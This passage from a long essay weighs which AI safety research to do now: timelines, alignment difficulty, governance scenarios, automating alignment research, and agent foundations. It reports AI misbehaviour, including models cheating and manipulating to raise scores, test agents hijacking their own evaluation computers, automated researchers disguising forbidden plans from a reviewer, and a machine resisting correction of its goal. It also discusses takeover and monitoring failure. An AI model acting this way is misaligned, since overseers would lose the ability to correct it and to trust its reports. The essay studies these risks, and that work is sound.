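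More recent evidence points towards acceleration. In November 2026, Christiano put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from a half two months earlier, though he had low confidence in the data (Infobae, *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026). Three researchers from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had spent weeks reviewing private data at Anthropic. Christiano said they reached a similar conclusion but could not publish the results.

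If progress accelerates, safety researchers will have very little time to react to problems. Shah and colleagues therefore want AI to accelerate safety research too. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* says AI companies have effectively admitted they will need this. If progress doesn't accelerate, people will have longer to do the research themselves, and preparing to automate it will be less urgent.

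The last of the five assumptions is approximate continuity, which means that gradual increases in computation and research effort will not produce large, sudden jumps in general ability. Jumps on individual tasks happen, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases where a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step. The two they describe, one on arithmetic word problems and one on a task chosen to be hard for language models, both involved increasing training computation roughly tenfold or more. Average scores across many tasks rise much more smoothly. Shah and colleagues can accept some surprises, provided they are not too large, too frequent or too general.

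If AI progress is continuous, researchers can test their methods on each generation of AI and correct mistakes before the next. The methods must cope with the next few increases in scale, but they don't have to work on arbitrarily capable systems. This lowers the priority of work like MIRI's 2014 search for a theory that would hold for any AI design. If progress is not continuous, a system could gain dangerous abilities before anyone has built defences against them, and tests on earlier systems would have given false reassurance. Shah and colleagues accept that if capabilities became completely unpredictable, adequate protection would take too many resources.

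Progress can be continuous in this sense and still leave safety researchers too little time. Suppose AI goes through ten generations, one each year, and a safety team needs six months to find and fix the failures of each, so it can keep up. If automated research compresses the ten generations into a single year, each one lasts about five weeks. Progress is as continuous as before and the team has as many chances to test its methods, but it has to work five times faster to keep up.

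### What the plan leaves out

One deferred risk is goal drift, in which a system learns so much while in use that its goals change. Shah and colleagues thought language models were still too weak at this kind of learning for the risk to need direct work. Part of their evidence was performance on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, and they recommended that researchers keep watching for improvement. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the Anthropic model of that name scored 97.5% on the first version of the test in July 2026. This removes one reason for deferring the problem, although solving puzzles does not show that a model's goals will drift.

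Shah and colleagues also defer work on the new risks from superintelligence and from systems that edit their own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). They expect to learn more about both before either arrives, and to have aligned AI help with the later work. Continuity is therefore particularly important to the plan, because a sudden jump in capabilities could bring these risks early.

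Other omissions have little to do with forecasts. Shah and colleagues leave out accidental errors by AI, which they expect ordinary safety engineering to handle well. They also leave out harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, because preventing these may require new norms or institutions, which a single company cannot create.

Their defences against misuse also rely on an assumption that is not among the five, that dangerous abilities will appear in frontier models from a few developers. A developer can then restrict access to its model, monitor users, and protect the weights from theft. But if someone could get the same abilities by combining several easily reproduced components, safeguards on one component would achieve little, because an attacker could rebuild it without them.

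### How hard is alignment?

People who agree about all five assumptions can still want different research if they disagree about how hard alignment is. By early 2026 some researchers had become much more optimistic about this. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at Redwood Research, quit his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment.

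Their confidence comes partly from how companies train language models. In the 2010s many researchers expected advanced AI to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, with no obvious way to pick up human values. Language models instead learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they have some grasp of ideas such as "helpful" and "harmful" before developers try to shape their behaviour. Dalrymple found current models more aligned than he had expected. He is also optimistic about using AI to oversee AI, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, says that basic versions of this have worked better than he expected.

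Garriga-Alonso also argues that alignment is easier than expected because researchers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. He thinks no new model will gain a decisive advantage, because new models need so much capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far progressed very smoothly. This is close to Google DeepMind's continuity assumption, but he also assumes there will be enough time between failures to learn from them.

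If this view is right, the most useful research is the kind that improves with practice. One example is work on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so they can study the problem and test fixes. Better monitoring also helps. Speculative theory loses most of its value, since its main purpose is to deal with failures that practical methods can't handle.

Someone can be more confident and still think the danger is large. Alex Turner, a core contributor to Google DeepMind's plan who has since left the company, thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected, but he still puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% (Shapira, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*). Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models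 aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt expects many methods to start failing once they are.

Christiano is much more worried. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. He thought the chance would be roughly even if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects the actual chance to be lower because he does not expect people to go that fast, and he stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion. In September, according to Infobae, he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

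Christiano's main technical argument is that training models to get high scores produces models that aim for high scores. These models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get those scores. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In one of his examples, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. Christiano thinks an attempted takeover would follow almost the same course, except that the agents would also treat humans as obstacles and aim for complete control.

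It is debatable whether an incident like the Hugging Face attack would lead to a takeover. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, suggests several ways a similar incident could end less badly: the AI might get its reward and lose interest in further control, it might decide that the consequences were too risky, or people might notice in time.

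These two views conflict less than they appear to from the numbers. Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple have good evidence about models that people can still correct, while Christiano is mostly concerned with what may follow in the next few years. Geoffrey Irving, whose arguments helped turn DeepMind towards language models, takes a middle position. He said in a June 2026 interview, summarised by Reed (2026), that companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence that they will keep working through the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence.

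The disagreement is mostly about whether correction will keep working. Evidence that training against cheating makes a model honest in situations the training did not cover would support Garriga-Alonso, while evidence that it only makes the cheating harder to detect would support Christiano. The speed of progress also matters, because even a reliable correction method is useless without time to apply it. Christiano seems right that past success is weak evidence here, since researchers could fail many times safely when the systems that failed were unable to do serious harm.

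Christiano's own research prepares for the possibility that correction fails. He runs the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case current alignment methods break down completely. In October 2026 he told reporters that RLHF "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. He put his centre's chance of success closer to 10% than 50%.

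The value of such a backup depends almost entirely on how hard alignment is. Suppose the backup works in 10% of the cases where the main methods fail. If the main methods have a 95% chance of working, the backup raises the overall chance of success by half a percentage point. If they have a 50% chance, it adds five points. So Garriga-Alonso could accept Christiano's estimate of his own odds and still see little point in the work.

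### What if governments slow AI down?

A technical agenda depends partly on what its authors expect governments to do. Christiano doubts that he will be doing any relevant research in five to ten years unless politics slows AI progress. Greenblatt thinks the danger depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it, and has written that international cooperation and heavy investment in safety could lower existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

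MIRI's Technical Governance Team set out four possibilities and about 400 research questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The ratings in the last column are the team's own judgements.

| Scenario | What happens | Examples of research it favours | Risk of losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop frontier AI, and later use them | Monitoring chips, enforcing a halt, planning for emergencies | Low |
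| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | Measuring the US lead, choosing safety work for AI to automate, recognising when to stop | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies continue with little regulation | Protecting weights and algorithms, transparency, easing competition between companies | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow each other down by threatening to damage rival projects | Studying methods of sabotage, how visible projects are, and how conflict might escalate | Medium |

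The team favours Off Switch and Halt and considers the other scenarios unacceptably dangerous, because it believes superintelligence built soon would probably escape control. Someone with Garriga-Alonso's view of alignment would presumably rate those scenarios as less dangerous, but might still want an off switch, which would also help governments deal with terrorism and geopolitical instability.

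Halting AI by agreement depends on verification, since no country will want to stop if its rivals might secretly continue. Training frontier models takes many thousands of specialised chips, so one approach is to track the chips and check what they are being used for. However, Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, after four years a secret project could train a model to the same level in the same time with only one sixty-fourth as many chips. Researchers would have to find ways to detect much smaller projects, or governments would have to restrict work on algorithms too. According to Zvi, Christiano wants a pause to cover algorithmic progress.

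Security also becomes more valuable when countries want to slow down. Christiano worries that if a company built a very powerful system and delayed releasing it for safety reasons, someone could steal the system or the techniques behind it. The company would then find it very hard to keep waiting, because it would be in a close race with a rival that might be less careful. A Threat of Sabotage, however, requires security that is strong enough to keep AI away from terrorists but weak enough for rival countries to see each other's progress and interfere with it, so better security could make the arrangement less stable.

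The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, made a more specific proposal in July 2026. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* calls for the US and China to jointly pause frontier AI for a couple of years while the industry prepares to develop it safely. According to Semafor, the plan includes some "pretty far-out" ways to stop countries from cheating, and still allows rapid economic growth from existing AI. Semafor's writer thought it read a bit like a fairy tale, because it needs world leaders to put aside politics and self-interest.

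The economics blogger Nicholas Decker doubts that researchers would achieve much during such a pause. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, he compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers fix particular faults as they find them rather than working out how to stop flying saucers from crashing before anyone has invented one. If he is right, a pause would delay the systems that researchers most need to study.

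*Nicholas Decker In Hell* answers with a thought experiment in which slow-witted demons enslave Decker and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, so he learns to behave. The demons then plan to make millions of copies of him with superhuman strength. They can infer little about what the copies would do from his good behaviour as a weak prisoner. This is a good reply to the idea that fixing faults in weak systems will be enough for strong ones, but Decker could still be right that researchers need contact with stronger systems to learn more. A pause would help most with work that does not need stronger systems, such as theory, verification, security and the study of existing models.

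Preparing for an AI slowdown can be worthwhile even if a slowdown is unlikely. Suppose an agreement to slow AI would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, but only if countries can verify it. If there is a 10% chance that they will want an agreement, a working verification method would cut the risk by two points on average. A monitoring method that cuts the risk by one point whatever governments do would be less valuable, unless the chance of an agreement is below 5%. The verification method may also make an agreement more likely, much as Critch expected interpretability to help regulation. If it raises the chance from 10% to 15%, the average reduction rises to three points.

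Each assumption changes which research is worth doing:

| Assumption | Research favoured | Research that loses value |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | Amplified oversight, robust training and monitoring of systems that learn | Methods for other designs, such as brain-like AGI |
| AI will surpass people | Using AI to help oversee AI | Oversight by people alone |
| AGI is plausible by 2030 | Methods that fit the current training pipeline | Agent foundations, formal methods and other slow work |
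| AI research may accelerate | Automating safety research and checking its results quickly | Projects that need years of human work |
| Progress is roughly continuous | Testing and correcting each generation of AI | Methods meant to work at any level of capability |
| Researchers can fix alignment by trial and error | Model organisms and better monitoring | Speculative theory and backup plans |
| Current alignment methods will fail on superhuman AI | Theoretical alternatives, security and ways to slow down | Small improvements to RLHF |
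| Governments can slow AI development | Verification, chip monitoring, security and long-term theory | Stopgaps designed for an imminent deadline |
| Governments will not slow AI development | Safety measures that companies can adopt quickly by themselves | Ways to verify international agreements |

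## Which work should be done now, and which can wait?

Even a very important problem, one whose solution would remove a lot of danger, can be a poor choice for this year if a year of work on it would achieve more later, when researchers may know more and have better tools. A way to check the goals of a superintelligence may matter more in the end than better security for next year's model, but the security work has to come first.

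### Early work and late work

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer might find out afterwards that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

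Other kinds of work are worth more if people do them early. A field heading in the wrong direction wastes less if it changes course soon. Training and better organisation pay off for longer if they come at the start. Growth can matter most, since Ord guessed that an hour spent early on bringing people into a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. Money, influence and supporters are also more likely to stay useful as people's understanding of the problem changes, because they can be redirected. Ord therefore recommended putting more effort into setting a course and building the field over the following decade, and more into direct research after that.

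Ord made an exception for research with many stages that must be done in order, like building the floors of a skyscraper. Extra people can't speed this up much, so it has to start early. He was least certain about this factor because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

Ord's recommendation depends on having plenty of time. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which left about 25 years. A student who needs five years of training contributes little if the danger arrives in three. The recommendation also depends on recruits eventually doing research and keeping the field's aims. Ord warned that fast growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. He also accepted that a field needs some direct research from the start to establish whether a risk is credible and to interest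 academics.

### Why early danger deserves extra attention

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to do more direct research now. If dangerous AI comes late, many people will have had a chance to work on it, probably in a richer world that takes the problem more seriously. If it comes early, only the people working now can help. Each of them therefore makes more difference if it comes early, provided that extra work brings diminishing returns.

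He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the work done. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200. The value of one more unit of work is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is all the work that people will do before the deadline. This gives:

value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on late AI = *p* × *n* × *r*

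Here *p* is how likely early AI is compared with late AI, and *n* is how well today's researchers can aim at the early problem compared with the late one. The last term, *r*, is the total work the late problem will receive if AI comes late, divided by the total the early problem will receive if AI comes early. Cotton-Barratt defined early AI as arriving within twenty years, and late AI as arriving in the fifty years after that. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians were 0.22 for *p*, 1.5 for *n* and 10 for *r*. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on late AI, even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

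This calculation treats future work as fixed, whereas Ord argues that early work attracts more work later. Cotton-Barratt therefore built a second model in which work on each problem grows exponentially, and raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher permanently. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received, rather than on the deadline. His colleagues' median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work as the early one. That gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on late AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. He expected the truth to be between the two models.

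The first model gives 0.12 using the lowest estimate for every term and 153 using the highest, although neither set of estimates may match any one colleague's views. The argument also assumes that early and late AI call for different research. If one method would work equally well in both cases, researchers don't have to choose.

The balance of effort may have changed since 2015. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord put his median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He wants governments and academics to hedge more against early AI, but he thinks the professionals already working on the problem hedge strongly and may even be betting on early AI. Under Cotton-Barratt's first model, each person who moves to the early problem reduces the value of adding another. If *r* fell from 10 to 2 and nothing else changed, the ratio would drop from 3.3 to 0.66.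 However, *p* has presumably risen, because forecasts now put transformative AI much sooner.

Ord cites AI governance as an example of slow work that succeeded. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field, and Ord didn't understand what he meant. Hundreds of people now work in it. According to Wiblin's summary of a later interview, Ord accepts that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he wants a balanced portfolio.

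### Leaving the research to AI

Some people who study AI strategy make a more radical case for postponing much of the work on aligning superintelligence. They expect AI to increase research capacity so much, perhaps a hundredfold, that most work done beforehand will hardly matter. They think people should concentrate on the decisions they will face before AI can help.

AI companies are already making similar plans, as OpenAI did when it set up its Superalignment team in 2023. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy in 2024, told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all intend to rely on AI more and more in their safety plans.

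Cotton-Barratt's 1/*x* rule shows how much this argument depends on certainty. Suppose people have done one unit of work on a problem, and AI will certainly do another 100 units before anyone needs the answer. One more unit now is worth 1/101, or about 0.01. If AI will do nothing, the same unit is worth 1. If each outcome has a 50% chance, the unit is worth about 0.5, which is about fifty times as much as when AI is certain to do the work.

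| Chance that AI does 100 more units in time | Value of one more unit now |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.01 |

A 50% chance of AI help therefore only halves the value of working now. Research projects often differ in value by more than a factor of two, so a good project on a problem that AI might solve can be worth more than a mediocre one on a problem that it won't. By the same rule, if two problems are equally important, and AI has a 90% chance of taking over one and no chance of taking over the other, the first should still get about a tenth as much human work as the second.

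It is hard to be more than 90% sure that help from AI will come in time. AI might become good at engineering long before it is good at philosophy. A company might keep its best systems for its own use, or the answer might be needed sooner than expected. Supporters of waiting reply that confidence above 90% is reasonable if AI makes a task very easy and many people want the result. That seems right for some tasks, particularly those with an obvious buyer.

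Human research on a problem that AI may take over is valuable mainly if AI doesn't take it over, so researchers should plan for that case and not rely on highly capable AI assistants to finish the work. Doing a little research on problems that people intend to hand over could also help them delegate, because it is easier to hire someone for a job you know how to do, and the same probably applies to delegating research to AI.

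### Evidence on what AI can take over

The most favourable evidence so far comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could invent training methods that make a language model behave better. They studied ten failures: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

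For each failure, a team of agents first surveyed the literature. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could read each other's findings but not the test questions, and they could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measured what fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method closed, so going from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions were disqualified.

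The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not known about, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat theirs on all seven. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to pass the best human idea. However, the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison between humans and agents. More surprisingly, giving the agents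 a human idea to start from did not improve their performance.

Another experiment was closer to what a company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best solution scored 65% on an automated audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This does not show that 60 hours of automated work can replace the rest of that training, because Sonnet 5 had been working to raise its score on that same audit and the early version had already had some alignment training.

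Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents reran an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others made training data that resembled the benchmarks, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method, though Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

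In all of this work, the agents had a score to improve. If a failure is new or rare, there may be no benchmark for it, so such agents would have no score to improve. Some failures may also appear only when an AI works for days, which would make each experiment much slower. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Independent tests without a fixed score have gone much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Opus 4.8, the same model that Chen and colleagues used. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit and further credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's two papers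 and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help and chose directions similar to the human authors'. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. When automated reviewers criticised a paper, the agent added caveats but kept the same approach. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

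Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the alternative, blind peer review, has problems too. Kirgis and colleagues mention an AI system that submitted three papers to a conference workshop in 2025, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold. When NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two committees, the results suggested that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

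Together, these studies suggest that once people have chosen a good way to measure a failure, they can already leave some of the search for fixes to AI models. People still have to choose what to measure and decide when to abandon a bad idea. Both findings are about models that have since been replaced, and the second could soon be outdated.

### Who checks the work?

The main objection to leaving alignment research to AI may remain even if agents become more capable. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the plan could fail even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Before a company deploys a new system, somebody has to estimate how likely the system is to be pursuing a hidden goal. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and studies of deliberately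 misaligned models, and then judge what the results imply. People are bad at such judgements, and they may not notice when an AI gets them wrong.

These errors could be harder to catch when an AI makes them than when a person does. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, or rely on an argument that nobody can follow. It will produce far more research than people can read carefully.

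Errors with a common cause are particularly dangerous. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of concluding that a dangerous model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 1 in 1,024. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that it is false and misleads every study, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 10%. Copies of one AI, trained on the same data, are likely to share such assumptions.

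Science usually recovers from such mistakes because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not get the chance to recover, because deploying a dangerous system could be the experiment that exposes the mistake.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already replied to much of this in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He separates research that people can check by experiment or formal proof from conceptual research, which they can check mostly by thinking about it. He would automate the experimental and formal work first. AI could then do an enormous amount of work on tools for judging the rest, such as methods for helping people evaluate AI output, understanding how a model will behave in new situations, and detecting hidden goals. People can also judge research partly by how the AI produced it, just as they trust a colleague's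 work partly because they know she is trying to get the right answer.

Carlsmith also takes some comfort from the fact that anyone who wants to automate difficult work faces the evaluation problem, so companies have commercial reasons to solve it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* was less reassured, because developers can eventually judge capabilities by something as simple as revenue and can try again after a failure. For alignment, they have to rely on fallible human judgement and may get only one attempt. If so, AI may speed up capabilities research sooner than alignment research, however hard people try to prevent it.

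Chen and colleagues' results support the first step of Carlsmith's plan. The next step is much less certain, because better tools for judging research also come from research, which somebody has to judge. One way to test the tools is to use questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest checking whether a tool helps non-experts reach the right verdict on tasks that normally only experts can check. They also suggest asking AI to hide errors in a collection of papers to see whether reviewers find them. Carlsmith's order of work still seems sensible, but these tests have to happen before companies depend on the tools. Carlsmith also worries that even if automation works, people won't leave enough time or spend enough money.

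### Work that cannot wait

The simplest test is to compare when AI could finish a task with when developers need the result. Suppose AI will be able to take over a task in three years and will then need six months to finish it. If developers need the result in five years, they can probably wait, but if they need it in three, people must do the work. Safeguards for the first AI systems that do alignment research can't wait, almost by definition, because those systems can't safely produce their own safeguards.

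Some work has to start early even if its deadline is distant. Training people, building institutions and winning political support all take years. AI may speed up the thinking involved, but governments would still need time to ratify a treaty. Long theoretical projects need to start early only if each step depends on the one before and AI is unlikely to shorten the work.

Researchers should also start early on work that will make it easier to trust research done by AI later. Finding failures that nobody yet measures, designing tests for them and learning how to catch an AI's mistakes would let people safely delegate more work. Choices that will be hard to reverse also deserve early attention, since help that comes after they are made is of little use.

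How much people should work now on conceptual problems that might become easy for AI depends on the chance that AI help doesn't arrive. The best problems to delegate to AI are failures that we can already measure well. A researcher should usually look for a way to measure a failure that has no benchmark rather than develop another fix for sycophancy, unless today's users need that fix.

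## Should safety research take the expected system design as given?

The kind of system researchers have in mind largely determines which problems they study, even when they all fear the same outcome. Sycophancy is a failure of systems that talk to people, and jailbreaks are mostly a problem for systems that take instructions in ordinary language. Neither is on MIRI's 2014 list of problems, because Soares and Fallenstein were not thinking about chatbots.

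Suppose a researcher worries that AI will take control away from people. If she expects a program that rewrites its own code, she needs to know whether each version will keep the previous version's goals. If she expects a neural network that learns from rewards, she needs a way for people to reward it correctly even when they no longer understand what it is doing. If she expects many separate programs that pass work to each other, she needs to find out whether together they could behave like a single agent.

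She may guess wrong. The value of her work therefore depends on the chance *q* that companies build her target system, and on the share *c* of the work's value that survives if they build something else. As a fraction of what the work would be worth if her guess were certain to be right:

value = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *c*

Counting full success as 1, a method that has a 60% chance of fitting the system companies build, and is useless otherwise, has an expected value of 0.6. A more general result with only a 20% chance of meeting its intended target has the same expected value if it keeps half its value when it misses.

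### Agent foundations

MIRI hoped for a high *c*, so it chose problems that any reliable agent would have to deal with. It called the core of this work "highly reliable agent design". In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) describe it as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

One of the problems was logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory deals well with uncertainty about tomorrow's weather, but it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Suppose a program will print a single digit after running for a year. The code fixes the answer, so an ideal reasoner who has read the code must give the right digit a probability of 1 before the program starts. A real machine with only an hour to compute might sensibly give each digit a probability of 0.1. MIRI wanted rules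 for assigning such probabilities and revising them as the machine calculates further. Every physical computer has limited time, so the problem arises for any design.

An agent that builds a more capable successor can't predict each of the successor's actions, because doing so would require being just as capable. It could instead try to prove something general, for example that the successor will act only after proving that the action is safe. But Löb's theorem, published in 1955, implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that reasons within such a system therefore can't use it to certify a successor that relies on the same system. It can certify a successor that relies on a weaker system, but that successor can in turn certify only successors whose systems are weaker still.

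Corrigibility, or accepting correction, shows most clearly why MIRI thought these problems did not depend on a system's design. Suppose a machine runs a steelworks with the goal of producing as much steel as possible, and expects to make 100 tonnes. Its operators realise that they also care about pollution and decide to change its goal, after which it would make 40 tonnes. Blocking the change would take effort that reduces output by 5 tonnes. The new goal may be much better for people, but the machine compares its options using its current goal. It would make 95 tonnes if it blocked the change and 40 if it accepted, so it blocks the change.

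Letting the machine learn its values gradually doesn't remove the problem. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that such an agent already has some values while it is learning others. Its existing values can make it less willing to learn new ones and more likely to manipulate the learning process.

Armstrong and researchers at MIRI studied a fix that adds a bonus to the machine's score when the operators change its goal. The bonus is just large enough to make up for the loss, which is 60 in this example. Accepting the change then scores 100 and blocking it scores 95, so the machine accepts it. But the machine has no reason to protect the operators' ability to make the change. If the control they use breaks and repairing it would take 1 tonne of steel, the machine scores 100 by leaving it broken and 99 by repairing it.

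The arithmetic is the same whether the machine is a neural network or a hand-written program. The machine only has to foresee the correction, have some way of preventing it, and choose by comparing future outcomes under a fixed goal. The last condition is a substantial assumption about design, because a system might be very capable without choosing in this way.

### Dewey's critique

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a detailed critique of highly reliable agent design in 2017. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for it. The version he found most convincing treats it as basic science: people may be unable to intervene once AI is capable enough, and if they don't understand how it should reason, they will probably make mistakes they can't undo.

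Dewey agreed that existing theories of reasoning were unsatisfying, but he doubted that better ones would describe the systems that companies built. He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest work was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, which is much less than MIRI hoped for. Open Philanthropy also asked outside computer scientists to review five of MIRI's papers, and tentatively concluded that the work had little potential compared with other technical research on the same risks.

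Dewey estimated that if researchers did little other alignment work, a mature version of MIRI's theory would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected researchers to do other work, and he thought training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve was more promising. Much of his remaining hope that the theory would apply came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the AI of 2017.

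Nate Soares replied that MIRI did not expect developers to prove their code safe. He was worried about early design choices that look minor but are very hard to fix later. His example was the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a decision from the early 1970s that still causes security flaws. This argument works well for systems that people design part by part, but it is weaker for neural networks, because developers make few explicit choices about how the networks reason.

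Even at 10%, Dewey wanted MIRI to continue at roughly its existing size, since hardly anyone else would do the work. Krakovna made the related point in 2017 that MIRI's research helps the field cover more of the reasonable possibilities, because it relies on a combination of assumptions that other groups are not exploring. A commenter on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes her.

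If nobody builds an agent that justifies its actions by formal proof, the work on certifying successors loses most of its use. Work on corrigibility would remain much more useful because it needs fewer assumptions. Dewey noted that researchers at Berkeley had taken up corrigibility and that his technical advisers had consistently found it more promising than the theory of reasoning. Taylor and colleagues also devoted part of MIRI's 2016 agenda to error tolerance, making sure that people can manage and correct a system's flaws. They wanted methods that would still apply to much more capable machine learning systems.

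### Prosaic alignment

In November 2016 Christiano argued that people might build advanced AI without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, by giving existing learning methods more computation and data. He called this "prosaic" AI and thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, although he claimed only that it had more than a 10% chance of happening.

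Even a 10% chance of prosaic AI may be enough to justify working on it. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work mattered perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years, and AI that came so soon was more likely to be prosaic. Suppose there is a 10% chance of prosaic AI within 15 years and a 90% chance of something else later. Multiplying each chance by the importance of the work gives 0.1 × 10 = 1 for prosaic AI and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for everything else. He also expected much of the research to apply to other kinds of AI, which would probably use many of the same techniques.

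Christiano argued against waiting until the design is known. Suppose five designs are equally likely and each needs completely different research. Work on one of them has a one in five chance of being useful, so knowing the design in advance would make that work at most five times as valuable. In general, the factor is at most 1 divided by the probability of the most likely design. Waiting also uses up time, and he thought researchers could already study most of what mattered.

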